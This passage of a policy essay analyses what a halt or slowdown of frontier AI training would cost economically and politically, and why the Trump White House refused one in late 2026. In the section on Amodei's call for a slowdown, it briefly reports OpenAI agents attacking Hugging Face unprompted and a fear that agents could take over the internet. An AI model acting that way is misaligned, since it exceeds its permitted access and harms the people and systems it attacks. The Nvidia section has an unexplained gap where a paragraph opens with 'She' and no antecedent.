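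These pauses are weak evidence of what a long general halt would cost. Both companies were selling models they had already trained, so pausing some training for a few weeks could affect revenue only months later, when a new model arrived late. Their rivals kept training, and suppliers of chips and electricity had no reason to expect fewer orders. Most importantly, investors expected training to resume. If a government stopped every developer for ten years, investors would lose that expectation and much of the reason for the high share prices would disappear. The episodes show at most that a leading company can stop part of its training for a few weeks without alarming its customers or investors.

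### What delay would cost in the long run

A pause would also postpone the growth that better AI might bring. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the economist Daron Acemoglu, gives one of the lowest well-known forecasts of that growth. It estimates that within ten years companies would profitably use AI for about 4.6% of the economy's tasks and save about 14.4% of the cost of each. Multiplying the two gives a gain in total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs) of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

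Aghion and Bunel, in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), applied the same method with different readings of the evidence on how many tasks AI can do and how much it saves. Their results range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. In 2023 economists at Goldman Sachs forecast that generative AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth for a decade if most businesses adopted it. Acemoglu's figure may now be too low, because he relied on experiments with models from 2023 or earlier and left out scientific discoveries that AI might make. The high forecasts assume that businesses reorganise their work quickly, which many have not done.

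The cost of delay follows from these forecasts. If AI would add 1 percentage point to growth each year but the boost starts a year late, GDP will stay about 1% below where it would have been without the delay for as long as the boost continues. If AI adds only 0.1 points, the gap will be 0.1%. The table shows the losses for a US economy of $31 trillion that would grow by 2% a year without AI.

| Boost to annual growth | GDP shortfall from a one-year delay | The same in dollars a year | GDP shortfall from a ten-year delay |
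|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 points (Acemoglu) | 0.07% | $22 billion | 0.7% |
| 0.1 points | 0.1% | $31 billion | 1% |
| 0.68 points (Aghion and Bunel's median) | 0.7% | $210 billion | 6% |
| 1 point | 1% | $310 billion | 9% |
| 1.5 points (Goldman Sachs) | 1.5% | $465 billion | 14% |

For a training halt, these figures are too high, because businesses could continue to adopt existing models. A shutdown would delay the whole boost.

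Developers might also catch up after a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives a formula for the remaining delay, which assumes that compute keeps growing during the pause and that researchers learn nothing in that time. If compute quadruples every year, as OpenAI's recently has, a one-year pause starting now would delay an advance due in one year by about five months, and an advance due in three years by less than two weeks.

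A pause of this kind would cost the economy very little, but it would also give governments and safety researchers little extra time before the most powerful systems arrived. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group cited in the paper, warns that compute left unused during an international agreement could lead to very fast progress once the agreement ended. A limit on chips would prevent this rapid catch-up, but the construction would be lost.

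### Weighing delay against catastrophe

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Stanford economist Charles Jones compares the growth AI might bring with the risk of human extinction. In his simplest model, AI raises incomes by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year, and society decides how long to use it before stopping for good. Another year of AI adds 10% of a year's consumption, while the expected loss from the extinction risk depends on how much people value being alive. Jones assumes that Americans now value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, which makes the expected loss 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is larger, so in the model society should keep using AI.

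As people grow richer, they value extra income less relative to staying alive, and society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra income loses its value:

- If it does so slowly (economists call this case logarithmic utility), society uses AI for 40 years. Incomes rise about 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is 33%.
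- If it does so faster (a curvature of 2 in the standard formula, where the logarithmic case is 1), society stops after four and a half years. Incomes are then 57% higher, and the total risk is about 4%.

The same rule sets a much lower limit on acceptable risk when AI brings less growth. If AI adds 1 percentage point to annual growth, continuing is worthwhile only if the annual risk of extinction is below about 0.17%. With Acemoglu's 0.07 points, the limit is about 0.01%. Someone who expects only modest growth from AI therefore has little economic reason to accept even a small risk of extinction. Jones finds that people would accept much greater risks if AI also cured diseases and lengthened their lives, because they would be trading one risk of death for another.

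Jones's model does not include a temporary pause. It assumes that the annual risk never changes, so research during a pause cannot make AI safer, and society can only continue or give up AI for good. If such research did reduce the risk, pausing would be more attractive than the model implies. In a later paper, Jones compares the cost of safety with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

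In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman model how fast businesses should adopt a technology that might cause a disaster. They assume that society gradually learns whether the danger is real, and that some industries could not stop using the technology after a disaster. Under these assumptions, it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up if nothing goes wrong. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a more productive technology should be adopted more slowly, because a disaster would do more damage. This conflicts with the usual claim that larger benefits from AI make delay worse.

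The result depends on people learning about the danger while they wait. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, objects in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025) that people may discover harms mainly by using AI. In that case, faster adoption can be better, especially if businesses can easily reverse it. His objection is stronger against a shutdown than against a training halt, which would let people keep learning from existing models. But they would learn less about the dangers of more capable models, since nobody could build one to test.

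## How economic reliance becomes a political cost

Economic losses deter a government from imposing a pause only if politicians expect to suffer for them. Politicians might fear a fall in investment, angry voters or a well-funded industry, and these pressures can conflict. In the United States in 2026, most voters wanted limits on data centres, but investors disliked the prospect.

### Why governments protect investor confidence

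Fred Block, an American sociologist, explained in 1977 why governments tend to protect business even when no company asks them to. His essay, republished by Jacobin as *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, argues that officials themselves need a healthy economy, because when output falls, the state has more trouble taxing and borrowing, and the government loses public support. Private companies largely decide how much a capitalist economy invests, so they have what Block calls a veto over policy.

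Investors don't need to coordinate to put pressure on a government. Each investor considers things like taxes, political stability and official interference before putting money into a country, and Block calls the sum of these judgements business confidence. He describes what tends to happen when a left-wing government wins an election and attempts major reforms. Speculators expect inflation and sell the currency. The government responds with controls on prices and imports, companies invest less, and unemployment rises until the government gives up its reforms or loses power, even if nobody intended to bring it down.

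Block wrote about governments that alarmed business in general, such as Salvador Allende's in Chile. A halt to frontier training would threaten only one industry, and investors could move their money to others. Block's theory applies to AI only because so many American shares and loans now depend on the AI industry. Block also thought business confidence was short-sighted, since investors consider politics only as it affects the market. They might therefore sell shares in response to a halt even if the halt protected them from a catastrophe.

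He made exceptions for major wars, depressions and postwar reconstruction, when governments have greatly expanded their role in the economy. Investment is already low in a depression, so the threat of a further fall matters less. By the same reasoning, a government might find it easier to impose a pause after an AI crash than during the boom.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom made a similar argument in 1982, which Farrelly (2007) summarises in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*. Lindblom argued that governments cannot order people to invest or hire, so they have to offer inducements, and reforms that weaken those inducements automatically lead to unemployment or slow growth. He thought this held back change without stopping it completely. Farrelly adds that an industry can also move abroad. If the US and China both halted training, frontier developers would have few places to go,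 though their investors could still turn to other industries.

### When the constraint fails

In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) used a formal model to check the logic of this theory. They concluded that, with the right taxes and transfers, a government could divide income between workers and owners in almost any way without reducing investment. But investment falls while owners are waiting for an expected policy of this kind to take effect.

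If a 50% tax applies only to profits that owners withdraw from a company, an owner who reinvests $100 gives up $50 of spending money. If the investment earns 10%, the owner can withdraw $110 a year later and keep $55, which is still a 10% return. But if there is no tax this year and everyone expects one next year, the owner gives up $100 today to receive $55 later, and will probably spend the money instead.

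Taxes and transfers could spread the costs of a pause but could not restore the lost production, because a pause forbids the activity itself. The finding about anticipation is more relevant, because a long debate about halting training could discourage investment before any law passed. Share prices fell after the November 2026 elections, although Congress had not limited data centres. Chip purchases could rise instead if, as Barnett thinks they might, states that foresee a global ban stockpile chips.

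### Structural and instrumental power

Political scientists call the influence that Block describes structural power, which business has because governments need investment. Instrumental power comes from deliberate acts such as lobbying, donations and personal access to officials. Block thought instrumental power mattered less, because governments would protect investment even without such acts.

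Trump's reaction to a public scare in September 2026 is a possible example of structural power. The Los Angeles Times reported, without naming a source, that after a whistleblower's warning about AI spread widely, he worried in private that public alarm could jolt a stock market concentrated in AI companies. If the report is right, he was anticipating what investors would do, and no company had to ask him for anything. He has also said publicly that the stock market probably influenced his campaign to reinstate Nvidia's chief executive, which is firmer evidence that share prices affect his decisions.

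Leading the Future is an example of instrumental power. Technology investors and executives launched this political fund in 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges, and it supports candidates who oppose strict AI regulation. Congress could weaken this influence by restricting donations, but a government that needed AI investment would still have reason to protect that investment. Lobbyists also benefit from this structural power, since a warning that investment will collapse is more persuasive when the economy depends on it.

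### Voters and the economy

Voters often support or reject the party in power based on how the economy has performed, a pattern political scientists call economic voting. Research in many democracies has found that governments tend to lose support when incomes fall or unemployment rises, and that voters give the most weight to the months before an election. A pause that caused a recession would therefore be most politically dangerous to a government shortly before an election.

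Fast growth is a less reliable way to win votes. The US economy grew quickly in the third quarter of 2026, yet 77% of Americans rated it only fair or poor in a Fox News poll cited by the Los Angeles Times, and 34% approved of Trump's handling of it in a CNBC survey. Inflation was high, and voters' main concerns included the costs of energy, transport and housing. Growth evidently did not make voters content. Democrats won the midterm elections that November, but this is weak evidence about AI because the president's party usually loses seats in midterms.

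Politicians also have reason to give more weight to a certain loss now than to an uncertain disaster later. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next 20 years, spread evenly over that time, and a halt would cut the risk in half. Over the two years before the next election, the halt would lower the risk from 1% to 0.5%. In 199 cases out of 200, it would not change whether a catastrophe happened before the vote, but voters would feel its economic cost in every case.

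Research on natural disasters suggests this problem is real. In a 2009 study of US elections, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in future damage. Voters may react differently once a danger is visible, and AI caused several alarming incidents in 2026.

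### What the polls say about Sacks's contrast

David Sacks argued in May 2026 that AI polled badly but growth did not. He is right that AI polls badly, at least on data centres and the speed of development.

| Question | Answers favouring restraint | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose building AI data centres in the US (New York Times/Siena, September 2026) | 61% oppose | 34% support |
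| Building data centres rapidly is mainly a good thing (Reuters/Ipsos, June 2026) | 64% disagree | 33% agree |
| How fast AI is developing (AP-NORC, published October 2026) | 64% too fast | 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China (Fox News, December 2025) | About 80% carefully | About 20% rapidly |

None of these questions mentions losses of jobs, growth or savings, so the answers don't measure how many people would accept a pause that made them poorer. The Fox News question includes a trade-off, but it concerns rivalry with China. It also contrasts "careful" with "rapid" development, and few people will say they oppose careful development.

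Support also falls as the measure becomes stricter. In the New York Times/Siena poll, 56% favoured limits on AI data centres but only 38% favoured a total ban on building more, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026). In a September survey reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans wanted AI to slow down, but very few wanted to stop it. Most thought the United States needed AI to be competitive and had to develop it faster than China. Sacks's warning against "stopping progress" was therefore in line with public opinion, but a slowdown would be much more popular than a stop.

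Voters care more about the economy than about AI. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote, and 44% said the same of AI. Among supporters of Republican candidates, the figure for AI was 34%. A politician could therefore more safely ignore public unease about AI than rising unemployment.

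But someone who ranks the economy first may be thinking of prices. In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll, 77% of Americans said they worried that AI would make electricity more expensive (Reuters, 2026). For people with that worry, more AI investment could make the economy worse. When AP-NORC asked about the government's priorities on AI, about eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important. A smaller majority said the same about growing the economy (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

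Data centres are especially unpopular with people who might have to live near one. A Quinnipiac poll found that about 73% of voters opposed an AI data centre in their community, as reported in The National's *Will Trump's data centre reckoning boost Democrats in the midterms?* (2026). In a Pew survey, 61% of voters said they disliked leaders who support building data centres nearby, while 8% liked them. Even among Republican supporters, 44% disliked such leaders and 14% liked them.

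There are signs that this affects votes. In a YouGov/Economist survey, support for Democrats rose from 54% in May to 61% in October among people living within about a mile of a data centre, but by only two points nationally, to 55%, according to Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026). Probably few respondents live that close to a data centre, so the difference is uncertain. Exit polls described in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Most Republicans opposed having one nearby but still voted Republican.

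Some candidates have responded by supporting limits. Helhoski reports in *Data Centers Are a Potent, Bipartisan Battleground in the Midterms* that the Democratic and Republican candidates for governor of Ohio both proposed a form of moratorium. Their plans would make companies pay more of the costs and meet environmental conditions. According to Mother Jones, a Republican running for governor of Alabama dismissed fears of data centres in July and later campaigned for strict regulation. By October, developers had cancelled more than $260 billion of projects in 2026.

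Economic voting gives politicians a reason to support data centres, but many have sided with local opponents instead. Supporters of a halt to frontier training could not count on those opponents and would have to rely on the more general wish for AI to slow down.

### How reliance grows

An economy can become harder to change as it invests in one technology, according to research on climate policy. Gregory Unruh introduced the term "carbon lock-in" in 2000 to describe how industrial economies came to depend on fossil fuels. Companies built power plants and pipelines that last for decades, while workers, regulators and consumers adapted to them. The industries that benefited also gained influence over policy.

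Part of the effect comes from money already spent. Suppose electricity from a new coal plant would cost $60 per megawatt-hour, including construction, and clean electricity would cost $50. Choosing clean power would save $10. Once the coal plant exists, running it costs only $30, so a policy of switching to clean power would now cost an extra $20, even though neither technology has changed.

AI companies have made similar commitments, but AI chips are often out of date after about five years, while a coal plant can run for 40. If companies stopped replacing chips, an economy's physical reliance on the chips would shrink within a few years. Buildings and power lines last longer, and so can the debts that paid for them. Businesses that have reorganised work around AI might also find it hard to go back.

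Lock-in of this kind is a stronger argument against shutting down AI services than against halting training, since data centres could switch from training to running existing models. A country that cannot give up the AI it already has may still be able to do without better models. But lock-in is just as strong an argument against a training halt if developers have borrowed so much, or ordered so much compute, that only better models could earn enough to repay the debt or pay for the compute.

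### Barnett's account of dependence

Barnett applies a similar idea to AI regulation. He lists 15 pathways by which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates each as reversible, difficult to reverse or almost impossible to reverse. He rates "societal dependence and public support" as difficult to reverse. He considers the political influence of AI companies reversible, and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse.

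In his account, dependence on AI and company influence increase each other. As society relies more on AI, the companies that provide it gain economic and political power, which they can use, perhaps along with persuasive AI systems, to build support for continued development. He expects that people may also come to value AI for medical discoveries or companionship, and that companies may win support by promising benefits that do not yet exist.

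In his paper, Barnett analyzes what could happen but does not measure dependence. He gives no threshold at which reliance would become difficult to reverse, and he says that nobody knows where the points of no return are. The American investment figures for 2026 support his concern about economic dependence, but the polls show much less of the public support he fears. He anticipates this, noting that lost jobs or misuse of AI could turn people against it.

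### Is AI "too big to fail"?

A company is "too big to fail" if its collapse would do so much damage that the government would feel compelled to rescue it. If lenders expect a rescue, they charge the company less interest, which encourages it to take more risk. The issue came up in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a conference that a federal guarantee could help finance the company's data centres. After criticism, she said OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop.

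Sacks replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He said the United States had at least five major developers of frontier models, and if one failed, others would take its place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said he did not want guarantees for the company's data centres and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. But in October OpenAI had asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. The companies and officials both rejected a bailout, but they still disagreed with their critics about how much other support was acceptable.

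Sacks's warning later that month about a recession is consistent with his opposition to a bailout. The economy could lose one developer without losing much investment, because rivals would take its customers, but a fall in the whole industry's spending would be harder to absorb.

Sacks's point that competitors could replace a failed company would not apply to a pause, which would affect every developer at once. A government can refuse to bail out any AI company and still regard the industry as too big to stop. It would also struggle to contain a general collapse. Kenneth Rogoff told the Los Angeles Times that a fall of 30% or more in share prices was entirely plausible before Trump's term ended and could easily lead to a recession.

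### Restrictions on other profitable industries

Governments have often restricted very profitable industries. Many have banned asbestos and leaded petrol, and limited where people can smoke and how companies advertise cigarettes. In 2020 governments closed much of the economy to slow the spread of Covid-19, accepting large and immediate losses. Many leaders became more popular at first, but voters could already see people dying in other countries.

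These examples show that structural power does not always stop governments from restricting a product, but most of the restricted products mattered less to growth than AI investment does now. Several also had substitutes. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and some of the companies that made them could sell replacements. AI developers have nothing to sell that would replace the profits investors expect from better models.

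The Montreal Protocol is a useful precedent for lowering the cost of a limit. Rich countries at first had about a decade to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals. Poorer countries had longer, and a fund later helped them pay for the change. Governments could phase in limits on AI similarly, giving companies time to cancel orders and builders time to find other work.

Under a gradual limit, share prices might fall before profits do, because investors react to losses they expect in later years. Przeworski and Wallerstein's finding about anticipation suggests that investment could also drop before the limit took effect. The total loss should still be smaller than under a sudden ban, since companies would keep earning money from projects they were allowed to finish.

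The government could afford to compensate workers but not shareholders. If a ban on building data centres put 300,000 people out of work, paying each of them $60,000 would cost $18 billion, or about 0.06% of US GDP. Repaying households for a $10 trillion fall in share prices would cost about a third of GDP. A promise to compensate companies could also encourage them to build more before the limit took effect, because taxpayers would bear part of the risk.

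Barnett recommends cheaper preparations that would let companies keep training models and building data centres. Governments could track where advanced chips are, develop ways to monitor their use, and require companies to report dangerous capabilities. Investors would have little cause to withdraw over these measures, so economic reliance is a weak reason for a government to refuse them.

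## Why the White House refused to slow AI in late 2026

President Trump responded to two falls in AI share prices in late 2026. In September the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slowdown, and he refused. In November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, and Trump pressed the company's board to take him back. Trump has admitted that the stock market probably influenced him in November. His September refusal is harder to attribute to economic reliance on AI, because he also believed that a slowdown would help China and that warnings about AI were a hoax.

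### Amodei's call for a slowdown

Public alarm was already growing when the companies spoke out. On 8 September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of developing powerful AI irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend), agreed with him and put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at more than 10%, according to *AI减速论”愈演愈烈 特朗普再度驳斥* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news service 财联社.

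Four days later Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the whole industry slow down. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and this had greatly sped up progress since about the summer. The other was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

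He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and wanted governments to require it of other companies.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei asked for a slowdown rather than a pause, writing that his plan "does not mean halting model training". He thought the halt that scientists proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He believed that with the models of 2026, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

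Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as agreeing. The companies needed Washington's help mainly because competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back a product, so Amodei asked for an exemption. Trump could have granted it without stopping any project himself, but if the companies had then agreed to hold back models, better ones would have arrived later.

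### How investors reacted

AI shares were falling around the world when markets opened on Monday 14 September. The figures below come from Choe's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026), dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026) and Asianet Newsable (2026).

| Shares | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −0.5% |
| Nasdaq composite index | −0.6% |
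| Nvidia | −3.4% |
| Broadcom, which designs AI chips | −4.8% |
| Arm, Marvell and Applied Materials, also in the chip industry | −7.1% to −9.7% |
| SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI | −10.7% |
| Software companies Intuit, Autodesk and Adobe | +5.3% to +7.8% |
| Cybersecurity companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Okta | +12% to +14% |

Investors had other worries that day. Brent crude oil neared $110 a barrel in the morning because of fighting in the Middle East, then closed at $105.68. The interest rate on ten-year US government bonds briefly reached 5%, and many investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates that week. SoftBank's shareholders had also learned that OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to go public.

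But oil and interest rates cannot easily explain why chip companies fell while software companies rose. Intuit, Autodesk and Adobe had lost value earlier because investors thought AI products would take their customers, so slower AI progress was good news for them. More companies in the S&P 500 gained than lost. This pattern suggests that Amodei's call moved AI shares but did little harm to the market as a whole.

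Some investors also expected companies to build fewer data centres, though Amodei had not proposed this. GE Vernova, which makes equipment for power stations, fell 8% in early trading, and the electricity producer Constellation fell 5.4%, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Stocks Drop On Calls For A Global Slowdown* (2026). But Ben Barringer of the investment firm Quilter Cheviot argued that computing power was so scarce that hardware makers would keep their revenue even if work on new models slowed, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Apele szefów gigantów AI o spowolnienie prac nad tą technologią*. Gene Munster, an investor who is optimistic about AI, compared the proposal to slowing from 200 miles per hour to 195.

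The economic damage was tiny. If household shareholdings fell in line with the S&P 500, households lost about $190 billion. If they cut annual spending by two cents for each dollar lost, they would spend about $4 billion less a year, or roughly 0.01% of GDP. But many investors did not expect the proposal to succeed, and investors would probably have sold more if Trump had endorsed it.

### Trump's reasons for refusing

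Trump had taken his position before American share prices fell on Monday, so the losses cannot have caused his refusal, though he may have expected them. On 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay, he dismissed fears of human extinction (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force*). On 13 September he told reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that guardrails were possible, but that the people asking for them were raising "things that won't happen".

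Over the next two days he gave several reasons:

- **China.** "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said. He argued that the United States was ahead, that more guardrails could cost it the lead, and that China would gain most from an American slowdown, NDTV Profit reports.
- **Economic growth.** He wrote that AI and data centres would drive economic development more powerfully than oil, gold, diamonds or the internet, and that nobody would stop them while he was president, according to 财联社.
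- **Disbelief in the danger.** He called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax".
- **Existing powers.** He said the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies. The only guardrail AI needed, he added, was a strong and smart president.

Trump could have refused to slow AI without the growth argument. A president who thinks the danger is a hoax sees no benefit in a slowdown, so he would refuse one even if it cost the economy almost nothing. The belief that a slowdown would let China win would be a reason to refuse even if the American economy did not rely on AI at all. The growth argument is also more about what AI might bring in future than about the construction and share prices that support the economy now.

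The president reportedly worried in private that public alarm could jolt a market full of AI shares and cause immediate losses. If the report is right, this worry may explain the way he refused better than it explains his reason for refusing. Fear of a panic would have given him reason to call the warnings a hoax as loudly as possible, because investors who believed him would not sell. If he had only wanted to keep ahead of China, he could have turned down the proposal while conceding that the risks were serious, as Vice President JD Vance partly did when he acknowledged that AI had risks people needed to consider.

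Economic reliance on AI might also have encouraged disbelief in its dangers. A politician who has promised voters growth from AI has a motive to dismiss evidence that the technology is dangerous. This is hard to test, because Trump's public statements would look the same whether he reached his view independently or because it was convenient.

### The accord and the talks with China

Two weeks after refusing a slowdown, Trump accepted milder measures by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology companies on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that the voluntary agreement covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it recommends steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed.

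The companies did not agree to train more slowly or build fewer data centres. Trump therefore accepted the part of Amodei's plan that would cause little disruption and left out the part that would delay new models. A government that wanted to protect AI investment would make this choice, but so would one that wanted to stay ahead of China. The choice fits less well with a sincere belief that the danger is a hoax, because auditors would have little to find if it were. Trump also had an electoral reason to sign something, since AI was unpopular and the midterm elections were five weeks away.

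Trump was similarly selective with China. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. But Trump rejected calls to use the visit to negotiate guardrails for the most advanced models, according to the Los Angeles Times. An incident channel might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding without requiring either country to stop any AI work.

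### Huang's resignation and return

Nvidia's value peaked at about $5.8 trillion in early October 2026. Its shares then began to fall as investors questioned the prices of AI companies and how much the industry was borrowing, Hindustan Times reports.

She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. The Justice Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had broken US export controls, and the company denied wrongdoing. The Chinese government rejected the spying claims, and Business Today's *'Correct and proper decision'* notes that US officials had not concluded that she was a spy.

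| Date | Event | Markets |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Huang resigns | Investors sell Nvidia shares more heavily |
| 17 November | The board says it does not intend to reinstate him | |
| 20 November | Trump praises Huang at a press conference | Nvidia ends the week down 23%, and the S&P 500 falls 3.7% in one day |
| 22 November | Trump publicly asks the board to rehire him | Closed |
| 23 November | The board reinstates him | Nvidia rises 31% to $165.05, and the S&P 500 rises 4.7% |
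| 3 December | Senators question him in public | Nvidia falls 1.3% during the afternoon |

Investors in companies besides Nvidia also had reason to worry. According to an analyst at Daishin Securities in Seoul, Nvidia had invested $55 billion in customers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and guaranteed another $111 billion for them, and they used the money to buy its chips. Nvidia had also promised to buy $390 billion of memory chips from its suppliers. The analyst argued that share prices fell, even though Nvidia's earnings had not, because Huang had in effect backed all these commitments.

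By 20 November the S&P 500 was about 12% below its October peak, partly because of losses after the midterm elections. If households' $40 trillion of shares had fallen by as much, households would have lost about $4.6 trillion. By Bivens's method, that loss would reduce their spending by about $90 billion a year, or 0.3% of GDP, which is more than 20 times the effect of the September fall.

Trump did not ask for Huang's return at first. When Huang resigned, Trump praised him and suggested that former Apple chief executive Tim Cook take over, Romm and colleagues report. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also called for new leadership at Nvidia but backed away from that position on television on 22 November, according to Mint's *‘Needed for America’s success’*. Trump pressed the board harder as the losses spread.

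Vice President Vance spent the weekend of 21 and 22 November making Trump's case to Nvidia's board for reinstating Jensen Huang, according to a source quoted in Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. TheWrap's *Trump Reportedly Joined Nvidia Board Meeting to Push for Jensen Huang's Return* repeats a Semafor report that Trump himself dialled into a board meeting. Trump told CNBC that he had convinced the directors, but declined to say whether he had joined the meeting.

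Trump also gave his "probably so" about the stock market's influence to CNBC, adding that the long term mattered more. According to Ta Nea's *Τραμπ για Nvidia* (2026), by the long term he meant Huang's knowledge of future chips, which he said nobody else had. TNOnline's *Trump* reports that in the same interview he compared Nvidia, as it was before the board's decision, to a rocket heading in the wrong direction. He also wrote that the country needed Huang at Nvidia to ensure the success of "the American Economy".

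The board gave different reasons in a statement reproduced in Mint's *Nvidia brings back Jensen Huang as CEO amid China ‘spy’ affair row*. It said the directors had voted unanimously after satisfying themselves about Huang's candour and ability to lead, and that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had made it confident that he posed no security risk. Independent directors would continue to investigate whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted him, and a new committee would oversee export controls.

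Trump's intervention did not end investors' doubts. On 23 November Nvidia was still 31% below its record price of $239.24. Some of the buying came from traders who had bet on a further fall and had to buy shares to close their positions. A strategist in Seoul noted that insurance against debt default still cost more than before the elections, which suggests that lenders remained nervous.

### Why the security concerns matter

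In most decisions about AI, helping companies build faster serves both Trump's pursuit of growth and his competition with China, so it is difficult to tell which matters more to him. Huang's case is informative because officials had security reasons to keep him away from Nvidia, while investors wanted him back.

The administration settled the security question quickly. Trump said he had given the directors the assurances they asked for, "at least with everything we know". He also said the Attorney General had found no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. But the Justice Department was still investigating Megaspeed, and several congressional committees had yet to question Huang. Trump could have asked Nvidia to wait a few weeks for those results, but that would also have kept investors waiting.

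However, Trump did not accept that security and growth were in conflict. He said of Huang, "The threat is losing him," and described Huang's departure as a greater danger to the country than his return. He suggested that Xi might have offered Huang a job, according to *Trump*, a report from the German news agency dpa-AFX. If Trump believed this, he was putting one security risk above another, not sacrificing security for share prices.

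The timing casts some doubt on that explanation. Trump first recommended a replacement for Huang, which he would hardly have done if he thought that losing Huang would endanger the country. He called for Huang's return only after Nvidia's worst week since 2008. He might also have done so because the board had refused to take Huang back on 17 November, but his own "probably so" makes the market the more likely influence.

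Trump has reacted to markets in other policy areas too. In April 2025 he postponed higher tariffs after steep market losses, and traders now use "Trump put" to mean the point at which they expect him to support prices. (A put is a contract that protects its owner against a fall in price.) If investors count on this support, they may take more risk with AI shares, which would make the next fall more costly and increase the pressure on him to intervene again.

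### Competition with China

Rivalry with China is the strongest alternative explanation for the September refusal. Trump repeatedly gave it as a reason, and his opponents accept part of the argument. Amodei wants to keep American chips from China and says that no slowdown should let China overtake, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He and Trump disagree mainly about whether the United States can slow down without losing its lead. China's foreign ministry criticised calls to curb AI development as fearmongering, which gave Trump some reason to doubt that China would slow down too.

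Rivalry with China explains the refusal of a joint slowdown less well than the refusal to slow down alone. If Trump's only objection were that China would continue, he should have wanted to find out whether Xi would accept limits, but he turned down the chance in September. He may have thought that China would cheat, or he may have wanted to win the race rather than stop it while America was ahead. His chip policy is also hard to explain by rivalry alone, since he lets Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a share of the revenue for the government. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, defends such sales by arguing that restrictions have not slowed China down.

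Republican senators, by comparison, attacked Huang at the hearing on 3 December despite Trump's support for him. AP's *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026) calls their willingness to break with the president startling. Huang told them that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold chips for that purpose. Pete Ricketts of Nebraska told him, "I don't believe a single word that you say." These senators were evidently prepared to hurt Nvidia's share price for the sake of security.

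Yet the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, also ruled out holding back on AI. "Sitting this race out is not an option," he said in his opening statement (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). For a politician like Scott, competition with China is enough to rule out an American pause, whatever happens to the market.

### Industry access and distrust of the AI companies

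AI executives have had a lot of access to Trump. In early December 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang met Trump and, separately, Republican senators to argue for chip sales to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). Trump approved sales of the H200 chip later that month, despite broad support in Congress for export controls.

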